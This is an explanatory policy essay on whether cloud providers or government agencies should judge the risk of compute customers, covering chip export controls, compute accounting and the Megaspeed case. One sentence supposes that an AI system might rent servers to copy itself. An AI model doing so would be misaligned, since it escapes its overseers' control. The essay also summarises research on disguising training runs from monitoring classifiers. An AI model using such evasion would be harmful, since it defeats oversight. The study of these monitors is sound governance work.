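# Assessing the Risk of Cloud Compute Customers: Cloud Providers or Government Agencies

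## How cloud customers are checked and who could judge the risk

Cloud customer checks are the steps a company that rents out computing power takes to identify its customers and decide whether to serve them. The model comes from banking, where the law requires institutions to identify their customers, watch their accounts and report suspicious ones, a practice known as "know your customer" (KYC). Since 2021 the US government has been trying to apply some version of it to the cloud. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, reported in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that commenters in the first consultation, in 2021, generally agreed that cloud companies should verify who their customers are. It is less settled whether the company itself or a government agency that receives its records should then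 decide if a customer is too risky to serve.

Customers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) rent processing power, storage or network capacity and run their own software on it. With a hosted email service, by contrast, the seller also supplies the software. The US government's proposed definition of IaaS also covers virtualized and managed services, according to *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, by lawyers at Morrison Foerster. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reported that three American providers, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud, held about two-thirds of a world market of roughly $180 billion. Providers also include neoclouds, which are younger, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and resellers, which buy capacity from another company and sell it on. Resellers make checking harder because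 the company that owns the machines may know who the reseller is but not who the reseller's customers are.

### What governments want to prevent

Allison and Triolo trace the American push to three problems that have little in common apart from the cloud.

The most prominent risk now is that companies barred from buying advanced chips can rent them. Export controls of October 2022, which BIS widened a year later, stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips directly to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent time on the same chips in data centers elsewhere. BIS had earlier advised that a company selling computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and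 Thailand then began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, and data centers in the region sold the computing power into China. Some of the chips were probably smuggled on to China as well, according to the same article, though smuggling, unlike renting, did not look lawful.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, foreign hackers have also used rented American servers to steal trade secrets and personal data, to spy, and to attack critical infrastructure, and they move quickly from one rented server to another. If they rent through a foreign reseller that doesn't record customers' identities, a court order to the American provider does not reveal their names. President Trump signed the first executive order on the matter in January 2021, after the discovery that hackers linked to Russia had broken into US government networks in the SolarWinds attack.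 Part of that attack hijacked Microsoft's cloud services, and checking new customers does not stop intruders who take over a service someone else already runs.

The third worry concerns large AI training runs that no government knows about. Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of data through many chips at once, which uses so much computing power that it is hard to hide from whoever owns the chips. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports when a foreign customer rents computing power to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argue for customer checks with broader aims, including early warning of sudden jumps in AI capability and a way to enforce safety rules on domestic developers.

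A check that serves one of these aims can be useless for another. A hacker may need only a few servers for a few days, and will lie about who he is. Egan and Heim would apply their scheme only to customers who use about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4. In 2023 that would have covered a handful of models and no hackers. A Chinese company that wants barred chips needs many of them for a long time, and its ownership is the fact that matters. A developer with a very large training run may be a respectable firm with nothing to conceal, in which case an official would learn very little from its name and more from the size and purpose of the run.

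### The steps of a check

The provider first collects information about the customer. Commenters told the Commerce Department that cloud companies had no uniform set of data and usually required only an email address and a means of payment. For large customers, Egan and Heim borrow a longer list from banking. It includes proof of incorporation, the registered address, the directors and senior managers, a tax number and a general description of what the customer wants the computing power for.

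Next the provider verifies what it has collected, mainly by comparing it with company registers and official documents. Egan and Heim expect little trouble here, since a company has already had to gather the same papers for its bank, and for an honest company that is surely right. Some commenters on the government's plans were more doubtful, arguing that skilled hackers know how to get around identity checks. A less familiar reason Egan and Heim give for requiring a real legal entity behind each large account is that an AI system might one day try to rent servers to copy itself.

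A verified company can still be a shell, so the provider has to find its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. In its reporting rule for companies, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, counted anyone with substantial control or at least 25 percent of the ownership. American chip rules use a different test, based on whether a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The two tests can give different results. For example, a Singapore company wholly owned by a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore has a Chinese beneficial owner but neither a Chinese headquarters nor a Chinese parent.

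When the customer is a reseller, the provider may have to ask the same questions about the reseller's own customers. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) warns that data centers may now need to know their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may give them no right to ask.

Once the provider has the names of the customer and its owners, it screens them against official lists. The two that matter most are the US Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies and BIS's Entity List, a public list of foreign parties to whom exports need a license. Screening is largely clerical work that software can do, but it will miss a company set up last month, which will not be on any list.

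After that, somebody has to judge the risk from the remaining facts, none of which proves anything on its own. Egan and Heim name several: a director with a current post at a research institute in a country of concern, internet addresses or large data flows that lead there, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more computing power than the best current models normally need. Compliance staff call such facts red flags, meaning they warrant further inquiry.

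Providers keep checking customers after an account opens, because customers change. They bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much computing power each customer has used and can compare it with what the customer said it wanted. A customer trying to stay below a reporting threshold may split a project among several accounts or providers. Bank customers did the same with cash transactions, which American banks had to report above $10,000, until Congress made it a crime. A provider can look for its own customers under false names, but it cannot see what they have rented elsewhere. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to share information, and the government to publish guidance on how to do so without breaking antitrust law.

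The last steps are reporting and refusal. A bank that suspects a crime must file a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) with the government. A cloud scheme might require similar reports, or reports of every training run above a certain size, and records of whom the provider accepted and turned away. To refuse a customer, the provider declines the account or cuts it off. Rented computing power is easier to control than hardware in this respect. As Egan and Heim point out, a provider can end access to its own chips at any moment, but nobody can recall a chip after shipping it to China.

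### Identity and risk

Everything up to the list check concerns identity, and identity questions, such as whether a company has a parent in Shenzhen, have right answers even when they are hard to find. Risk judgment is the decision whether to accept a verified customer, and it has no right answer at the time someone must make it. Suppose a Malaysian company has genuine papers and real owners and appears on no list, but is four months old, will not explain where its money comes from, and wants several hundred of the newest chips. Two careful people with the same file could disagree about whether to accept it. More documents would help only up to a point, because the two disagree about how much suspicion is enough to refuse a customer.

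Governments can judge some risks in advance, so that exporters only need to identify the customer. BIS does this for individual companies by putting them on the Entity List. The headquarters test does it for a whole class of companies, because the license requirement applies to a Chinese firm whether or not anyone has judged that particular firm dangerous.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leaves companies to judge the cases it cannot settle in advance, using the legal term "knowledge". Under US export rules, a company knows something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and BIS can infer that awareness from a deliberate effort not to find out. BIS's rule on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), relies on this definition. A seller of advanced chips must be able to show that a foreign data center checks who its customers are and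 who owns them. If the data center refuses to answer, or cannot, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt, as the National Law Review article explains. The seller must therefore judge the data center's customers, and is penalized if it judges badly.

The distinction also affects what an agency could do with the data. Allison and Triolo thought it unclear whether officials could determine the risk at all from the information cloud companies collect. Customers would have to report much of the more revealing detail themselves, such as how they test their models for safety.

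### Two ways to divide the work

In the pure form of the first arrangement, the government writes a general rule, and the provider collects and verifies customer information, weighs the risk and decides whom to accept. Officials see a customer's file only if they investigate, and a provider that accepted the wrong customer is held responsible. How well this works depends on enforcement. Egan and Heim note that American banks largely ignored their duty to report from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did little to enforce it, and that reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

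In the opposite arrangement, the provider passes raw data to an agency, which judges the risk. The provider still collects names and usage records, because nobody else can, but it sends them without assessing the risk, either routinely for all customers (a bulk transfer) or only for those above a certain size. Officials compare the data with what they already know and tell the provider which customers to refuse. The provider is responsible for the accuracy of its records and for carrying out the order, while the agency is responsible for the decision, to the extent that agencies are held accountable.

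Every scheme now in use or under serious discussion gives both companies and government a role in judging customers. A bank decides for itself whether to keep a customer and also reports its suspicions to FinCEN, which acts as regulator, investigator and intelligence unit. Egan and Heim would have the government define high-risk customers and have providers find and report them. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, providers would identify foreign customers and the Secretary of Commerce would decide which of them to shut out. Under BIS's 2026 rule, chip sellers and data centers make the first judgment, but officials decide each license application case by case. One condition on certain chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, makes the recipient of the chips responsible for screening out unauthorized remote users.

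Allison and Triolo suggest giving cloud providers a minor role. AI developers would report their training runs to their own governments, those governments would exchange selected information, and cloud companies would only confirm that the customer had filed its report. This might reassure allies who dislike sending their companies' secrets to Washington. But it relies on developers to come forward, so it does little about the customers the export rules are meant to stop.

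As of December 2026, the main binding American rule is from BIS and has been in force since 19 November. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the data center gives restricted-country companies more than a set amount of computing power (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The 2024 proposal to make American providers identify all their foreign customers appears never to have become a final rule.

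Whether providers or an agency should judge the risk depends partly on what each knows, what incentives providers have and how much work is duplicated. An agency may have classified intelligence, for example that a company whose documents are in order buys on behalf of a foreign military, and may be unable to share it with a provider's compliance staff. The provider knows more about the customer's technical use, including how many chips it uses, for how long and how they are connected, even if it cannot see what the customer computes. Providers also have a commercial incentive to accept customers who pay well, and fear of penalties may lead them to refuse harmless customers who bring in too little revenue to be worth the trouble. Duplicated work is the least discussed consideration. Five providers may each investigate the same customer, where one agency could do it once, but an agency that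 starts again from the raw data also repeats much of what the provider has just done.

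## What a cloud provider can see of its customers' workloads

A cloud provider learns about its customers mostly from the records it creates while billing them, maintaining its machines and dealing with fraud. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that such records equip providers to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, and describe four roles. As securers, providers protect customers' models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store information about who used which machines and for how long. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and activities, and as enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. Providers can verify only what they can observe, but that includes a good deal even without looking at customers' code.

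### Five layers of data

Heim and colleagues sorted the data into five layers, using conversations with providers and the privacy policies of large and small ones.

| Layer | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
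| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | By changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do, and others could with existing tools | By changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | Does not arise |

Identity checks depend on the customer layer, which includes details such as the customer's name and is the easiest layer to fake. The billing layer is much harder to fake because the provider assigns the machines itself, so a customer that rents 2,000 chips cannot appear to have rented 200.

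Cluster-level data comes from the provider's own equipment, such as power meters and network switches. Machine-level data covers activity inside the machines, including the share of time a chip's cores are working and the speed at which data moves in and out of its memory. In six interviews between late 2023 and early 2024, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collected both kinds to understand customers' workloads and improve their service. Some of these measurements could expose details of the data a customer is processing.

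Cloud providers promise in their terms of service not to look at customers' code and data without permission, except to keep the machines working properly or when the law compels them. A provider may therefore know that a customer kept 4,000 chips busy for six weeks without knowing whether the result was a chatbot or a model for designing proteins.

### From chip-hours to training compute

Several laws single out AI models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the main thresholds. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶, as did President Biden's executive order until its repeal in January 2025. No meter in a data center displays this number, but a provider can estimate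 it from billing records. Heim and colleagues call the technique compute accounting, and in its simplest form it is one multiplication:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of use × utilization

A chip's utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that it reaches, which is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40 percent is a reasonable guess at its utilization. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, could therefore perform about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. Reaching 10²⁵ would take roughly 10,000 chips for a month or about 3,200 for three months.

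The estimate depends on the guesses. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. The figures used above give about 32,000, and most of the difference comes from the chip speed each calculation assumes. An error of a factor of two would not move a customer with 1,000 chips for a month across the EU threshold, but it could move one with 6,000. Providers can replace the guesses with measurements by reading the chips' own counters. Power draw is a poor substitute because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

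A customer's total compute use, even if measured perfectly, is only an upper bound on the compute used in any single training run. The customer might have trained one large model or twenty small ones, or spent the month answering users' questions with a model it already had. Network traffic helps narrow this down, because machines that exchange large amounts of data are probably working on the same job. Heim and colleagues also want providers to record how fast a customer could compute as well as how much it computed. A developer that trains a model in stages, switching providers before it reaches the threshold, keeps its total low at each one but still rents an unusually powerful cluster each time.

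### Telling training from other work

To determine what customers used chip-hours for, a provider needs workload classification, which sorts workloads into types, mainly training a model and running a finished one (inference). Large training runs are recognizable because they use tens of thousands of chips almost constantly, with regular bursts of traffic among the machines and little traffic with the internet. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask large customers to declare what they are doing, compare the declaration with an automatic classification, and investigate when the two disagree or the classifier is unsure.

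When Heim and colleagues wrote, the best evidence came from academic computing clusters, where classifiers told apart AI workloads of ten designs with about 95 percent accuracy. They thought a 5 percent error rate might still be too high if a mistake led to a report to a regulator.

Later experiments did better, at least on honest customers. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine basic counters, including power, temperature and memory in use, once a second from nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work, so a provider that judged 1,000 customers who weren't training models by a single half-minute sample each would wrongly flag about 30.

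Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and refitting the classifier to catch them. This produced 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. The classifier caught every disguise it had already seen. It did worse against new ones, catching between 43 and 87 percent when the evader could study the inner workings of an earlier version. The disguises that worked best ran on a single chip. When training was spread over several chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it, because chips that train together exchange data in a way that is hard to hide. This is encouraging for detecting large runs, but the tests used at most eight chips, and a frontier run uses thousands.

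Hiding a workload also takes extra computing power. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and identified training with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings. They then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The hardest to detect hid light fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small part of a model, among ordinary inference. A classifier not trained on this disguise caught 48 to 88 percent of it, depending on the model, and adding a rule that looked for a characteristic dip in power raised the figure to at least 98 percent. A customer using these disguises needs 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same training, and cannot keep the extra hours off its bill.

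These methods may become less useful over time. Developers now use more computing power for inference and for adapting finished models, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become too unreliable for regulation. That would weaken rules about training runs more than export rules, because BIS's rule on rented chips depends on how much computing power a restricted-country company receives, which a provider can determine only with billing records and accurate ownership information.

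### Where the provider loses sight

The most common gap in a provider's view is probably the simplest, a customer that uses more than one provider. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes two ways to split a training run. The developer can train in stages, moving the partly trained model from one provider to the next, or train at several providers at once and periodically merge the results. Seferis and Fist think detection is feasible if each provider classifies its own workloads and reports the large ones to the others or to a central body. Their argument assumes that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run. Heim and colleagues add that the next generation of models will need about ten times as much compute as today's largest, so if the compute threshold is set just above today's largest models, a developer would have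 to find more than ten capable providers to stay below it at each one.

That reasoning is sound for the largest runs but does not help with a Chinese company that wants a few thousand chips. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), an industry rating of companies that rent out AI chips, tracked 209 of them, and using several is not suspicious in itself. Nebius' *Multi-cloud AI infrastructure in action* advertises a session on training across several clouds as a way for ordinary teams to control costs and avoid dependence on one vendor. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across many sites, and the developers of a model called INTELLECT-1 pooled machines from many contributors.

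When customers rent through a reseller, the owner of the machines still sees the reseller's total chip-hours. It may also see from the traffic that, for example, 3,000 of the reseller's 5,000 chips are working together. It can then infer that somebody is running one large job, but not who.

In bare-metal rental, the customer gets a whole physical machine and installs its own operating system, so the customer controls the counters that Rahman and Tajdari relied on. Their tests of cloud customers assume that the provider controls the machine's basic software, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that whoever controls it can forge the readings or replay old ones. The provider still has its power meters and network switches. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested how well training could be detected with a single meter for a whole facility. Training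 alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, which leaves a faint rhythm in the power supply, and their method detected at least 96 percent of the runs that were not disguised. But their data came from a simulation, and any other load with a similar rhythm also triggers the detector.

With confidential computing, the chip protects a customer's code and data so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. Providers already promise not to look, and they can still see how many hours and how much power a customer uses, so they mainly lose the option to inspect a workload under a court order. The same technique might one day help with checks by letting a customer prove a single fact, such as which dataset it used, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully tested this in commercial use, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026),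 a survey of the two fields, reports that confidential computing can still add substantial overhead to training.

### What large providers know about attackers

The largest providers also learn about attackers from sources that have little to do with workloads. Microsoft and Google employ threat-intelligence teams that follow hacking groups for years and study their tools and methods. Microsoft's team publishes reports on groups including the Russian one behind the SolarWinds attack, and in 2022 Google bought Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. Both companies also run email services for huge numbers of users, so they often see attacks from the victim's side. When a hacker rents a server under a false name, the server's internet address or software may match an earlier attack even if the hacker's paperwork looks valid.

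What cloud providers' security teams know about threats helps with only one of the problems governments want to solve. It can expose hackers, because they leave traces at their victims. It can't expose a Singapore subsidiary set up to rent chips for a Chinese AI company, because the subsidiary attacks nobody and leaves no such traces. The teams also miss some attacks, as SolarWinds showed.

A neocloud or small regional operator usually has nothing comparable, though it may see its own machines very well. CoreWeave's *Why Your AI Cloud Training Strategy Is Failing* promises customers "deep observability into both hardware and workload performance", which is marketing but fits what Heim and colleagues heard in their interviews. A small operator lacks a record of past abuse across millions of accounts, a view of abuse from the victims' side, and staff with time to pursue doubtful cases. It could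 buy some of this from security companies. But a provider with thirty large customers may know each of them better than Amazon knows any of its own, because its engineers helped them set up their clusters.

### The same data at an agency

Suppose providers sent an agency everything they collect except code and data, as far as the law allowed. The agency could then add up a customer's computing across providers, which no single provider can do. A customer that rents 3,000 H100s for a month from each of four providers uses about 3 × 10²⁴ operations at each, well under the EU threshold, but about 1.2 × 10²⁵ in total, which is above it. Seferis and Fist would have providers report under customer identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy. The total would then be only as reliable as the identity checks that let all four providers recognize the same customer. The agency could also compare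 names with intelligence it cannot share.

Pooled data would improve classification too. Rahman and Tajdari found that a classifier fitted to one type of chip could fail badly on another, but one fitted to eight types recognized undisguised training on a ninth at least 99.4 percent of the time. An agency with data from many providers could build a better classifier than most small operators could.

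A government agency's analysts would be less able than the provider's engineers to interpret unusual usage data. If a cluster runs at full capacity for a month and then goes idle, the customer may have finished a training run or left over a pricing dispute, or a network switch may have failed. The provider's engineers usually know which, and if they don't, they can ask the customer the same day.

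An experiment on a single chip suggests how much such context can matter. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a monitor that an outside inspector could use to detect unpermitted work on a chip, based on recordings of its permitted work. With complete recordings, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of hidden training. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, a mistake an inspector would notice quickly. In another version, the recordings used to set the alarm level included the idle chip, but those used to define permitted work did not. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day and raised no false alarms, so nothing in its output showed that it had failed. Someone who had run the machine would be less likely to leave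 out idle periods, though a provider's own classifier could fail in the same way.

A classifier gives a probability that a workload is training, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it counts as suspicious. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to choose a low threshold and accept false alarms, and a provider to choose a high one to avoid bothering legitimate customers.

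Heim and colleagues would leave most of the data with providers, who would report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would spare ordinary customers, but an agency that receives only these reports cannot find a customer with 3,000 chips at each of four providers, because none of the four has reason to suspect anything. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* suggests a government program through which providers would share information to catch split training runs. It would need little more than the customer's identity, the type and number of chips, and the hours used. These records are the easiest for an outsider to interpret and, apart from the name, the hardest for a customer to fake. Power readings and machine counters are more useful to the provider, whose engineers can tell a training run from a broken switch.

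## Why a provider may accept too many customers or refuse too many

A provider that judges its own customers earns a margin on each one it accepts, and risks a penalty if it accepts one the government wanted kept out. If it cares only about profit, it accepts a customer when

margin > probability that the customer is bad × probability of detection × penalty

As a hypothetical example, suppose a customer would bring in a margin of $2 million and has a 5 percent chance of being a front for a barred company. If it is a front, the government has a 10 percent chance of finding out and imposing a $50 million penalty. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.10 × $50 million, or $250,000, so the provider accepts the customer. If the government were certain to detect fronts, the expected penalty would be $2.5 million and the provider would refuse, although 19 of every 20 such customers are harmless.

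With the same numbers, the provider accepts any customer whose chance of being bad is below 40 percent if the government catches one bad customer in ten, and below 4 percent if it catches all of them. Neither cut-off depends on how much harm a bad customer would do, because the provider pays the penalty and other people suffer the harm.

If the penalty does not shrink with the size of the account, a provider is more likely to refuse a small customer than a large one with the same risk. A customer with the same 5 percent risk but a margin of only $20,000 still has an expected cost of $250,000 at the lower detection rate, so the provider refuses it and accepts the $2 million customer.

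Weak enforcement makes a provider less willing to pay to investigate its customers, as well as more willing to accept them. Suppose an investigation could settle whether the $2 million customer is bad. If detection is certain, the provider would otherwise refuse and earn nothing, so the investigation is worth up to $1.9 million, the average margin from accepting only the 95 percent of such customers who are harmless. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the provider already earns $1.75 million on average by accepting everyone unchecked, so the investigation is worth at most $150,000.

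### Accepting the wrong customers

The best-known suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud with Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. According to Shilov's summary of a New York Times investigation, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state investors. Business filings described in Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations* show that Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024.

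Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records of $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One is a refundable $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems. The records do not show who used the computing power or that any hardware reached China, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*.

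Press coverage often conflates two accusations that differ in legal status and strength of evidence. One, for which the evidence is fairly good, is that Megaspeed rented chips located outside China to Chinese companies. According to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money in 2024 and is its largest customer. But such rentals were largely lawful until November 2026.

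The other accusation is that Megaspeed sent chips into China, which would break US export law, but the evidence is circumstantial. Crypto News Navigator reported in late 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 chips, and that customs records repeatedly showed more hardware than was known to be in use. The extra chips could be in storage. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left his country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. When BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List in November 2026, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Alibaba disputes Apex's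 listing.

Under the formula, almost any margin justified renting to Alibaba, because the expected penalty was close to zero. Megaspeed could accept Alibaba without being dishonest. The one limit was an older license requirement. WilmerHale notes that, according to BIS, it already applied when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data center, with more than half of its computing power. In November 2026 Nvidia told data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. That condition would keep an operator just inside the older limit and still let it earn nearly half its revenue from China.

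Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had become Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the Commerce Department began its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. The formula would predict this timing if the request made Nvidia think detection was more likely, but a careful seller would do the same, since a request from investigators is itself a red flag. In December 2025 Nvidia said that its own review had found no diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders.

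Other cases involve smuggled hardware. Fortune (2026) reported that federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), the sham company is a Bangkok firm and Alibaba was one of several end customers, which Alibaba denies.

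In October 2024 the US arm of Canada's TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to violate the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. It agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department and regulators. According to the Justice Department, the bank failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over six years, about 92 percent of its volume, and three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One network gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. Executives had kept the compliance budget flat as the bank grew.

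TD mostly saved money by not looking for suspicious customers, rather than identifying them and deciding to keep them. Not looking makes more financial sense when a company doesn't expect to be caught. The eventual penalty was more than four times the sum laundered, but for years it must have seemed unlikely to the people who set the budget.

### Refusing the harmless ones

Banks also refuse too many customers. Regulators call it de-risking when a bank drops customers, sometimes a whole class of them, to avoid the work of telling good ones from bad. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, surveyed banks along the border with Mexico for a 2018 report. It estimated that 80 percent had limited or not offered accounts for customers considered at high risk of money laundering, because those customers drew closer attention from regulators. GAO said only that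 this "could indicate" de-risking, and some of the customers were no doubt laundering money. But the banks' stated reason was the regulators' attention, which harmless cash businesses also attract.

The Treasury Department's 2023 de-risking strategy reached a similar conclusion. It found that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions, and that compliance costs were one of the things that reduced it. De-risking most affected small and medium-sized money transmitters, charities working in dangerous countries, and foreign banks that sent few payments through American ones. These are comparable to the cloud customers with the $20,000 margin. The Treasury also warned that de-risking pushes payments out of the regulated system, so officials can no longer see them.

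No official study has yet counted refusals by cloud providers, and the rule most likely to cause them took effect only in November 2026. But a provider can expect similar pressures. The rule's threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and applies to the combined computing power of linked data centers. An operator with a handful of small customers that have Chinese parents might find it cheaper to drop them all than to keep adding up their use. It could also refuse a Singapore start-up with a Chinese founder, though the headquarters test does not cover such a company.

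### Whether officials judge more neutrally

Moving the decision to an agency removes the most obvious source of bias, the provider's profit margin. But governments have their own interests in who gets chips, and these can include a share of the sale, much like a provider's margin. Under a policy announced in December 2025, the US government allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS then stopped presuming that it would deny licenses for such chips and began reviewing applications case by case.

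Diplomacy also affects government decisions. In 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew a rule limiting chip exports to most of the world after chipmakers and foreign governments complained, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. An elected government is entitled to weigh commercial and diplomatic interests, but they have little to do with whether a particular customer is dangerous. A provider that relied on the government's judgment would not know whether it was based on those interests or on the customer's risk.

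Megaspeed is again the clearest example. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted it on the Entity List for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (The Korea Times, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China (Global News, *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed it, although investigators may have had their own reasons to wait.

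The delay affected other companies too. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) reports that BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. BIS added none between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing, and The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the government had held off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

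The November 2026 rule on rented chips exposed the same split. BIS announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say of its own rule. WilmerHale interprets this wording as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If so, the answer a customer receives may depend on which department is in charge at the time.

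Lutnick has also been accused of having a private interest. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, The New York Times reported that he had tried to weaken limits on chip sales. It also reported that the company due to run a Malaysian data center for a Chinese technology giant is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he used to lead. The report does not establish that this connection influenced any decision, and the White House said that Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick.

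Unlike a provider, an official gains nothing by accepting an obscure customer and loses nothing by wrongly refusing it. But if she accepts a company that turns out to supply the Chinese military, she may have to explain herself to Congress. In the formula her margin is zero, so any risk is a reason to refuse. Large customers can get a minister or an ambassador to argue for them, which small ones generally can't, so an agency may end up favoring the same customers as a profit-seeking provider. US law keeps individual license applications confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many harmless companies BIS has turned down.

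### Changing the provider's calculation

The simplest remedy for lax providers is a larger penalty. In 2025 Lutnick and another senior Commerce official said they wanted to raise penalties for export violations significantly, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). Past fines left room for an increase. In 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei, and estimated that the fine was more than twice the profit from those sales. If a company knows its customer is barred, a fine of exactly twice the profit deters it only when the chance of detection is above one half. But a larger penalty doesn't help a provider tell harmless customers from bad ones. In the invented example, raising the penalty to $500 million has the same effect as making detection certain, and the provider refuses the 19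 harmless customers along with the bad one.

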